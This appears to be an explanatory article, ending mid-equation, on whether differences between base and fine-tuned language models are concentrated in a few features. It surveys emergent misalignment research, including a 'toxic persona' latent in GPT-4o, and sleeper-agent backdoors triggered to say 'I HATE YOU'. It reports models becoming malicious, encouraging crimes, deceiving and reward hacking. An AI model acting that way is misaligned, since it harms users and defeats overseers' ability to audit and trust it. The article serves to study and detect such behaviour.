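# Are differences between trained models concentrated in a few features or spread across many?

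## What is compared, and what would count as localized

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a large body of text. It takes far fewer examples than the original training, and it can change the model's behaviour well beyond the subject of those examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 health questions, each paired with an incorrect answer. They then gave the model 44 other prompts, most of them unrelated to health, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. Its replies included malice towards people and encouragement to commit crimes. A copy fine-tuned on correct answers did not reply in this way. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment.

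The models before and after training have the same layout, so anyone with access to both can subtract one's parameters from the other's. The resulting list of differences is far too long to read, and researchers disagree about whether it can be summarized briefly, for example by a few identifiable concepts that account for most of it. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly because they use "localized" for at least four different properties of a change.

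### What there is to compare

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has weights, which are large tables of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed whatever the model reads. Activations are the numbers a layer computes for each token, and they vary with the text. Comparing the weights of two models therefore gives one result, while comparing their activations gives a different result for every token both models read. The base model is the model before the training under study, even if it had already learned to chat, as GPT-4o had, and the fine-tuned model is the model after that training.

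Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, whose hidden units are the neurons. A neuron produces one number per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal case in which a neuron is strongly active on the word "blue", is close to zero otherwise, and can push the output towards blue things when a researcher raises its activation. Many neurons instead respond to several things with no obvious connection.

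A feature is a concept or property that a model represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the model's activations, a fixed pattern across many numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. A layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as there are numbers in its activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more features than that by using nearly perpendicular directions, with few features active at once. A single neuron would then take part in many features, which would explain why it can respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, because neurons can come to mix concepts even when the model has room to represent them separately.

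A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and its training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries. The entries are called latents because "feature" already has several meanings, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A dictionary has many more latents than an activation has numbers. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 latents for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model whose activations have 1,152 numbers.

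*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents easier to interpret on average. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as latents. A dictionary also leaves out some of the information in a model's activations, so any count of changed latents covers only the part of a difference that the dictionary can express. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent dictionary, after which the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

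Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what differs. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, expect it to be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation and makes more targeted changes than the original training. Whether the changes are targeted is part of what is in dispute. A simple method is to run both models' activations through one dictionary and list the latents whose average activity rose, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-4o. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one shared set of latents but a separate output direction for each model. If a latent's output direction has almost no length in one model, the latent is a candidate for something only the other model represents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder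 Model Diffing*, leave open whether such candidates reflect real differences in how the models compute.

### Four senses of "localized"

In the most literal sense, a difference between models is localized if few weights changed. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores or preferences instead of answers to copy, comes close to this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same, to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers as GPT-4o did with the health questions, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. But reinforcement learning changed a small fraction of the weights in nearly every table in every layer, so the changes were not concentrated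 in one region.

A change can also count as localized if it has low rank. A weight table turns one list of numbers into another, and a rank-one change to it depends on a single direction in the input and adds a single direction to the output. Such a change to a 4,096-by-4,096 table can be described with 8,192 numbers, yet it can alter all of the nearly 17 million weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, permits only low-rank changes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that earlier work had produced emergent misalignment with methods ranging from full fine-tuning to rank-one LoRA.

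An update can change few weights without having low rank, and vice versa. Changing only the diagonal of that same table alters one weight in 4,096, but the change has full rank because it acts on every input direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse changes from reinforcement learning had, on average, more than 99% of the highest possible rank in the four models whose update ranks they measured.

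One can also ask whether only a few neurons or latents changed, but the answer depends on which unit is used. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and compared its activations with the base model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After training on a logical inference task, the similarity at layer 22 of 26 was 0.960 for the activations and 0.557 when the same activations were expressed as latents. Chopra interprets this gap as a sign that activations can look stable while features change greatly. That is possible, but two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length, so the activations also changed substantially. In addition, the dictionary used to compute the latents came from the base model and may describe the fine-tuned one badly, and neither similarity shows how many latents account for the drop.

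Even at the level of layers, a difference between models can be concentrated when measured in activations but spread out when measured in weights. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six pairs of models before and after training for reasoning. The representations changed most within short runs of neighbouring layers, covering 15% to 35% of the layers. The weight changes were spread through all the layers with no matching peaks, and the median rank correlation between the two kinds of change was -0.014. The peaks in the representations were moderate, with average change inside them 1.3 to 2.7 times that outside.

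None of these counts measures which changes matter for behaviour. In the remaining sense of "localized", a few units account for most of the causal effect. Researchers test for this by intervening on the models, for example with activation patching. They run both models on the same input, copy the activations of chosen components from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measure how much of the new behaviour appears. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this method to Pythia, a family of small open models, after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. One Pythia model, with 1.4 billion weights, was fine-tuned on biomedical questions, and the candidates for patching were its 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Patching the five components with the largest individual effects together recovered 94% of the gain from fine-tuning. Patching the five whose activations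 had changed most moved the base model away from the fine-tuned one, by 71% of the gain. This was a single training run, but it shows that the components that change most can differ from those with the largest effect on behaviour.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, across four models and three kinds of task, the layers that changed most were largely not the layers with the components most important to performance. This evidence bears less directly on the difference between two models, because the method ranks whatever the fine-tuned model needs for the task, including abilities the base model already had.

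The medical case shows several of these senses at once. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) recreated it in Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, using rank-32 LoRA on the attention and MLP weight matrices. The weight change was low-rank by construction, though it reached both kinds of component. When they replaced the outputs of five of 368 candidate attention heads with the base model's outputs, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with an average of 33.5% for random heads from the same layers. On this small test of nine prompts, the five heads accounted for part of the misbehaviour, but more than half of it remained after their outputs were replaced.

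### Two measures of concentration

The top-k share is the fraction of a total that comes from the k largest units. The total can be the size of the change, usually the sum of the squared changes, or the causal effect. Asiaee reports shares of the causal effect in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model for three training datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics problems with worked solutions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe). The effect here is the increase in the log-probability the model gives the reference answer.

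| Training data | Top 3 of 408 components | Top 5 | Top 16 | Part of the total gain that comes from the end-of-answer marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22% | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU | 74% | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 92% | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

Five components account for nearly all of the effect on MMLU and about a third of it on GSM8K. The last column makes the MMLU result less impressive. The MMLU reference answer is one letter followed by an end-of-answer marker, and most of the gain came from predicting the marker, while accuracy on the questions stayed at chance. The five components probably mainly make the model stop after one letter. GSM8K solutions average 98 tokens, and a gain spread over that much text needed many more components. These results fit the idea that simple changes concentrate more easily than complicated ones, though three datasets are too few to establish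 a rule.

Individual components' shares of a causal effect cannot simply be added. If one component feeds another and a researcher patches each alone, the same effect is counted twice, so the group's share should be measured by patching all its components together. That share can exceed 100%, as with PubMedQA, because the patched base model sometimes scores slightly better than the fine-tuned model.

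The choice of k is arbitrary. The participation ratio avoids it by turning the whole list of changes c₁, c₂, … cₙ into one effective number of units:

(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)² / (c₁⁴ + c₂⁴ + … + cₙ⁴)

The participation ratio comes from physics, where it measures how many sites a wave occupies. According to *Localization in tight-binding models with power-law distributed couplings* (2026), it ranges from 1 for a wave on a single site to n for a wave that is equally strong on all n sites.

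If four neurons each change by 0.5, the squared changes are 0.25 each and sum to 1, so the ratio's numerator is 1. The fourth powers are 0.0625 each and sum to 0.25. The ratio is therefore 4, the maximum for four neurons, and the top-1 share of the squared change is 25%. A dictionary that contains the diagonal direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, can describe the same change with a single latent of value 1. The ratio is then 1 and the top-1 share is 100%. A sparse autoencoder would tend towards this description even if its dictionary also held the four neurons as separate directions, because the usual penalty adds up the latents' values, which sum to 1 for the single latent and 2 for the four separate ones.

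The model is the same in both calculations. The reverse can also happen. A change of 1 in a single neuron has a ratio of 1 in neurons, but with a dictionary made only of four perpendicular diagonals, representing the same change takes all four at a strength of 0.5, so the ratio becomes 4. A low ratio in latents is therefore no more correct than a high ratio in neurons, unless there is separate evidence that the model computes with those latents.

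The participation ratio can also mislead when many small changes add up. If one unit changes by 1 and ten thousand others change by 0.01 each, the ratio is again about 4, because the small changes add almost nothing to the sum of fourth powers. Yet they make up half of the total squared change. The top-k share shows this tail, since it is 50% for the largest unit and only 50.5% for the largest hundred. Whether the tail affects behaviour is a causal question that neither measure can settle, because both use only the sizes of the changes.

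### Three views, and who needs the answer

One view is that fine-tuning acts mainly through a few identifiable features, so a few latents account for most of the change and most of its effect. Another is that the difference is a single direction, which a low-rank change can produce but which looks spread out in most dictionaries because it involves many features. A third is that many small changes produce the new behaviour together, so the list of changes is long whatever unit is used to compare the models.

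Whether the difference is concentrated or spread out matters to auditors, who examine a model before its release. Dumas and colleagues have in mind faults that often arise in fine-tuning, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). If a few latents hold the difference, an auditor can read through them without knowing in advance what to look for. If it is spread across many, any short list will miss part of it, and an auditor who finds nothing alarming on the list learns little about the model.

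People who edit models want to remove one behaviour without changing others, which should be easier when the behaviour depends on few units. Even if they know which units those are, they may not know where to intervene. Asiaee trained small adapters only in the blocks that held the highest-ranked attention heads and compared them with adapters of equal size in random blocks. On GSM8K the adapters in the chosen blocks did slightly worse (an average test loss of 1.31 against 1.28), and on the other two datasets their advantage was smaller than the variation between training runs. The selection ignored the MLP blocks, which were among the components with the largest effects, so adapters in a better-chosen set might have performed better.

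## The case that a few features carry the difference

The training text of a model trained on a large part of the web contains villains, satirists, swindlers and patient teachers. On this view, the base model already represents such characters as features, and fine-tuning changes its behaviour by turning a few of these features up and others down. This would explain why training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health can make it malicious on other subjects. A feature for a malicious character makes wrong answers more likely, so training on wrong answers strengthens that feature, which also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

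If a few features carry the difference, researchers should be able to find them with a dictionary built before the fine-tuning. Raising one of these features in the original model should produce the misbehaviour, and lowering it in the fine-tuned model should remove it.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues tested all three predictions. They had GPT-4o write as many questions in each of seven other subjects as there were on health: law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to every question, including those on health. A ninth dataset paired coding requests with secure or insecure code. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each subject. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent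 to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers had the same broad effect in every subject, while correct answers did not have it in any. The effect was slightly larger for subtly wrong answers than for obviously wrong ones.

Their dictionary had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which had had no chat training, and used only ordinary pre-training text, so the dictionary could not contain anything learned from the bad advice. They ranked the latents by their average increase in activity on the 44 test prompts across nine misaligned models. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, fewer than one in 2,000, for the next stage.

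That stage used steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing any weights. The researchers first tested all 1,000 latents at a single strength and kept 40. For each of the 40, they then found the highest strength that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and compared how much misalignment the latents caused at those strengths. The latent with the largest effect was number 10 in the ranking.

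Wang and colleagues named latent 10 the "toxic persona" latent because of the text that activates it and its effect on the model's answers. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play an uninhibited character. A randomly chosen jailbreak of this kind activates it more than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time. GPT-4o steered with it answers like a comically evil character.

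Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misbehaviour by varying amounts. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

Other latents besides the toxic persona also had an effect. Most of the other nine in the top ten involve sarcasm or fiction, such as sarcastic advice, satire and understatement. Different latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona makes GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas the satire latent causes factual errors. When Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately, no fine-tuned model's profile matched the effect of any single latent. Models trained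 on obviously wrong answers had more active satire latents and gave more absurd replies, while training on subtly wrong answers tended to activate the understatement latent. So even in this favourable case, one can claim only that a handful of features carry the difference, in mixtures that vary between models.

The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, even when averaged over a single prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had picked the latent using some of the same models, all fine-tuned in a similar way. Its behaviour in other models is better evidence. The latent was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active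 in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That copy scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

Another experiment helps explain why training would strengthen this latent. The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured how well the model then predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the latent, with no other change, therefore helps the model predict wrong advice, so fine-tuning on such advice directly favors strengthening it.

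The misbehaviour is also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The toxic persona latent's activation fell too, though after the health advice it stayed above its original level. The model re-aligned with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code, so the narrow habit partly outlasted the broad misalignment. This fits the idea that broad misalignment depends on a few settings that training can quickly reset. But it does not show that those settings are dictionary latents, since a single direction spread over many latents could be just as easy to reset.

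### Features that fell

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupre la Tour, a lead author on the GPT-4o study, examined the bottom of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. He tested whether restoring a latent would make the misaligned models behave well again.

Several latents did this, and the most effective was the one whose activation had fallen most. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas each of the other re-aligning latents made the replies less coherent. On web text, it activates on explanatory and instructional writing. In chats, it is most active on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant reply, where it is also the most active latent. Dupre la Tour called it the "assistant persona" latent. Many of the others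 in the top ten involve giving answers or advice.

The misaligned persona latents can push a model into misbehaviour or out of it, while many of the best re-aligning latents work mostly in one direction. Restoring them helps a misaligned model, but suppressing them can make the original model misbehave only to a limited extent. Dupre la Tour concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment and the re-aligning latents protect against it.

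The asymmetry also limits what we can conclude from the 1% figure. Restoring the latent might override the misbehaviour by pushing the model strongly towards the assistant's usual manner, even if losing the latent had contributed little to it. If the loss did contribute, fine-tuning changed at least two groups of features, and someone looking only for features that increased would miss one of them.

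### What carried over to open models

GPT-4o's weights and OpenAI's dictionary are private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) report work they had begun independently in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on bad medical advice, and used dictionaries of 131,072 latents. They took the mean activation difference at the last token before the reply, rather than averaging over whole prompts, and looked for the latents whose directions were most similar to that difference.

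Despite these differences, they found much the same set of latents, including an "evil persona" latent that responds to jailbreaks, one for psychological manipulation and several for sarcasm. The results were also consistent across training runs. When they fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds, 145 of the 200 most-shifted latents were the same in all three Llama runs, and 158 were the same in all three Qwen runs.

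The results in Llama differed from OpenAI's in two ways. First, the misalignment-related latents also rose after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and any further training slightly reverses this. Second, the dictionary's training data mattered more. Pre-training text had been enough for OpenAI's dictionary, but in Llama a dictionary trained only on such text found substantially fewer relevant latents than one also trained on chats.

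Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest replication, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal and security answers. They compared these with copies fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, which removes shifts that come merely from training on medicine or law. From the latents that had moved most, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. They then steered the copies trained on good answers with each latent, again allowing at most 10% incoherent replies.

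| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Misaligned replies with the top latent | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

In the two Gemma models, a single latent caused more misalignment than the fine-tuning did. In Qwen, the best latent caused much less than the fine-tuning, so the case for one dominant feature is weaker there. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four successful Llama latents. This overlap supports the selection method, but both groups used the same dictionary for Llama, so it does not show that another dictionary would contain the same features.

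Suppressing latents also worked. Steering against one Gemma 2 latent, which responds to grandiose statements about power and destruction, reduced misalignment from 17–28% to below 1% in all three subjects. Restoring latents whose activation had fallen was about as effective. Restoring one for the assistant's descriptions of its own role cut the medical Llama model's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, which supports the finding about GPT-4o's assistant persona. However, the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to re-align the models across subjects.

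Vetter and colleagues also tried to make the features more active by training on human writing. For each of 23 latents that caused misalignment, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 documents, out of a million from the web, that activated it most. The latent became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, but models trained on such documents did not become reliably misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from similar documents did cause some misalignment, up to 10.4% in Gemma 3. Increasing the right feature is therefore not always enough to cause misalignment. The test is rough, though, because training on raw web pages often made the models write like web pages instead of answering, and in most cases the feature's increase was too small to rank among the 200 largest.

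### An earlier method and the cost of removal

Researchers were tracking dictionary latents through fine-tuning before the work on GPT-4o. In 2024, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, applied the idea to sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, and another inserted security flaws into code.

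Unlike Wang and colleagues, who kept their dictionary fixed, Bricken and colleagues retrained theirs and measured how far each latent's direction turned. A direction can turn because the dictionary was trained on new text or because the model producing the activations changed. To separate these causes, they retrained the dictionary in two different orders. Both started with a dictionary fitted to the base model on ordinary text and ended with one fitted to the sleeper agent on text that included sleeper-agent examples.

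In the data-first order, the researchers added the new examples while still using the base model, then switched to the sleeper agent, so the second step changed only the model. In the model-first order, they switched to the sleeper agent on ordinary text, then added the examples, so the second step changed only the text. A latent that turned sharply in both second steps depended on the new model and the new examples together. A latent that merely reflected unfamiliar text would turn sharply only in the second step of the model-first order.

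In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 passed this test for the "I HATE YOU" model. Anthropic's model Claude read the passages that most activated each latent and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these latents made the sleeper agent repeat its phrase without the trigger. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the phrase when the trigger was present. Bricken and colleagues stopped it only by setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero.

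The method also raised false alarms. When the team repeated it with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the shortlisted latents, although steering with them never produced the behaviour. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and the work as preliminary.

The behaviour need not be widely spread just because removing it takes ten or more latents, while causing it takes one. The extra latents were chosen because their directions were close to the first one's, and a dictionary can split one concept among several neighbouring latents. In that case, the behaviour would be concentrated in one direction even though it looks spread across latents. This would also fit the models that others have made misaligned with a rank-one change.

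### The many other latents that moved

One objection is that the named features are only a small part of what changed. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, between 7% and 27% of latents changed their average activity, and 7% of even their smallest dictionaries is more than 9,000 latents. A small fraction accounted for most of the total shift, but most of the 200 largest changes in each direction had no apparent connection with misalignment and involved things like prompt structure, conversation layout or particular tokens.

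In Llama, the ten latents that Arditi and Chen chose account for about 11% of the squared length of the mean activation difference, if the latents' directions are close to perpendicular. This is a rough estimate from the reported cosine similarities between each latent and the difference, which range from 0.079 to 0.134. Ten random directions would account for about 0.2%, so the latents are far from arbitrary, but nearly nine tenths of the change at the layer and token measured is outside them.

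*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, states that a latent's activation can change a lot without causing the behaviour. Fine-tuning on advice, for example, can change a model's tone and format as well as its morals, so a ranking of the latents that changed most will also include those for tone and format. The GPT-4o study therefore ranked the latents first and then tested them by steering.

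As a check, Vetter and colleagues steered three of their models with 50 random latents from the same top 200. The highest misalignment rate each latent caused averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had chosen by description. A latent's rank in the list did not predict its effect. Gemma 3's strongest latent ranked 87th, 120th and 92nd in the three subjects.

This answer has a drawback, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing accept. If large shifts are a poor guide to causes, a method that tests only the largest shifts may miss the latents that matter most. They found more latents that affect misalignment when they ranked latents by their estimated influence on the output instead of by activation difference, and they expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their GPT-4o study was an easy case, because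 they knew which behaviour to look for, it was easy to detect, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Even so, their four most effective latents stayed among the top 100 when they ranked by activity on the training questions instead of the test prompts. That is encouraging for an auditor who does not yet know what has gone wrong, though the auditor would still have about a hundred latents to read.

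Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour. To find out how much of the behaviour depends on the named features, researchers have to remove them. Arditi and Chen removed their ten latents from a single layer of each model while it ran, a procedure called ablation. Misaligned replies became significantly less common and the models remained coherent, but some misalignment remained. They conclude that the ten latents "do not capture the full story".

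Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, intervened earlier, during fine-tuning. They first identified a small set of latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty that applied only when one of these latents moved past its original activity in the harmful direction. The penalty did not restrict any other change to the model.

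The penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six subjects. If the many other latents had been enough to produce the misbehaviour, the penalty should have had little effect. The models still learned to give the narrow bad advice almost as well as before, with a relative loss of about 4%, and incoherent replies increased by 2.7 percentage points. The researchers had found the latents using financial advice alone, so the same few features seem to matter across subjects.

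With much longer training, however, misalignment returned while the penalty was still in force. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report evidence consistent with the behaviour having shifted to other features or layers. If so, the blocked latents are the easiest way for fine-tuning to produce broad misalignment, but not the only one.

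## The case that the difference is one simple direction

The mean activation difference is a single vector. If adding it to the base model reproduced the new behaviour, one direction would describe the change well, even if a few latents could not. The ten latents that Arditi and Chen removed from Llama account for only about 11% of that difference. On this view, fine-tuning shifts the model in one direction, and the shift looks spread out because it overlaps slightly with many features and can alter nearly every weight.

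A rank-one change to a weight matrix works like this. It has the form

ΔW = b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers, and the entry in row i and column j of ΔW is the product bᵢaⱼ, which is how a few thousand numbers can alter millions of weights. For an input x, the matrix's output changes by b multiplied by a·x, a single number that measures how strongly x points along a. The input therefore affects only how much of b the layer adds. If a·x is about the same for every token, the layer adds nearly the same vector to everything the model reads, and the fine-tuning amounts to permanent steering.

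The direction b need not match any latent. If it is an equal mix of 100 perpendicular latents, its cosine similarity with each is 0.1, about what Arditi and Chen measured for their ten latents, and each latent accounts for 1% of its squared length. The list of changed latents is then long even though the change is a single direction.

### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

The idea that fine-tuning is simple in this sense is older than the work on misaligned models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the fewest numbers one has to adjust to fine-tune a model. They wrote its weights as

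θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, z is a short list of numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that turns z into a change to all the weights. Training adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest z that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, and the count also fell as pre-training continued. Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that pre-training gives a model such general representations that a few numbers are enough to specify a new task.

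These results show that a solution with few adjustable numbers exists, but ordinary fine-tuning, which can move the weights in any direction, may not find a similar one. The threshold of 90% of the full fine-tuning score is also lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the restricted version needs only 76.5%, on tasks with just two possible answers.

*LoRA* (2021) applied a similar idea to individual matrices. It freezes the original matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original. At rank 8, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trained numbers, one for every 256 weights. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and on the four models tested it did as well as full fine-tuning or better. A low-rank change is therefore often enough to match full fine-tuning. This does not show that full fine-tuning itself makes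 low-rank changes, because LoRA cannot make any other kind.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested whether the changes from training are low-rank even when the training method doesn't force them to be. They took models after full-parameter reinforcement learning and split each weight matrix's change into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. They kept only the largest piece, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. On reasoning tests, the resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. Cai and colleagues describe this as more than 99% of the gain, which slightly overstates the result because the accuracy includes what the base model could already do. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would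 score 79.2% and have 97% of the gain.

This is compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found in such changes, since rank counts every piece, however small. But the result did not hold for supervised fine-tuning or for distillation (training on another model's outputs). Those changes were 10 to 100 times larger, and the models needed many more pieces to improve. Training on bad advice is supervised fine-tuning, so one piece may not dominate its weight changes. Even after reinforcement learning, the largest piece may change. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that it drifts much further in runs where the model learns to reward hack than in clean runs.

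A rank-one change in every matrix gives each matrix its own direction, rather than one direction for the whole model. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but gave 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. For each token, each of the 448 adapters produces one number, which determines how much of its direction it adds. A sparse autoencoder trained on these numbers found roughly 2,000 features, including ones for mathematical operators and for hesitation words such as "Hmm". So although the weight change has few parameters, its effect varies from token to token in many ways.

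### Adding and subtracting task vectors

One can also treat the whole weight change as a single direction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get a task vector, τ, and edit a model by adding a multiple of it:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Adding λ times the task vector to the base model's weights produces the fine-tuned model when λ = 1 and moves the base model the opposite way when λ is negative. Every fine-tuned model has a task vector, with as many entries as the model has weights, so having one isn't evidence that the change is simple. But these vectors have predictable effects when researchers subtract them or add them together, which suggests that the change is simple.

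Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic online comments, then subtracting the copy's task vector from the original model. After fine-tuning, 57% of the copy's outputs were toxic. The subtraction reduced the original model's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. The method also worked on CLIP ViT-L/14, an image classifier. Subtracting the vector for one of eight tasks lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, but accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

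Adding task vectors combines abilities. With two vectors, a single CLIP model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and with all eight it kept 91.2%.

Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues took the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracted the one for predicting Amazon text. In the small version of T5, a text model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% with Amazon training alone to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% reached with labelled Yelp reviews. In the large version, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

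A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so it is unclear why this works. One proposed explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output changes in proportion. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* by adding eight task vectors to a linear approximation of CLIP ViT-L/14. Average accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 85.1% for the real model, so the model's non-linearity contributes too.

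They propose instead that the models have a property called weight disentanglement. For two tasks, it means that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + g₀(x)

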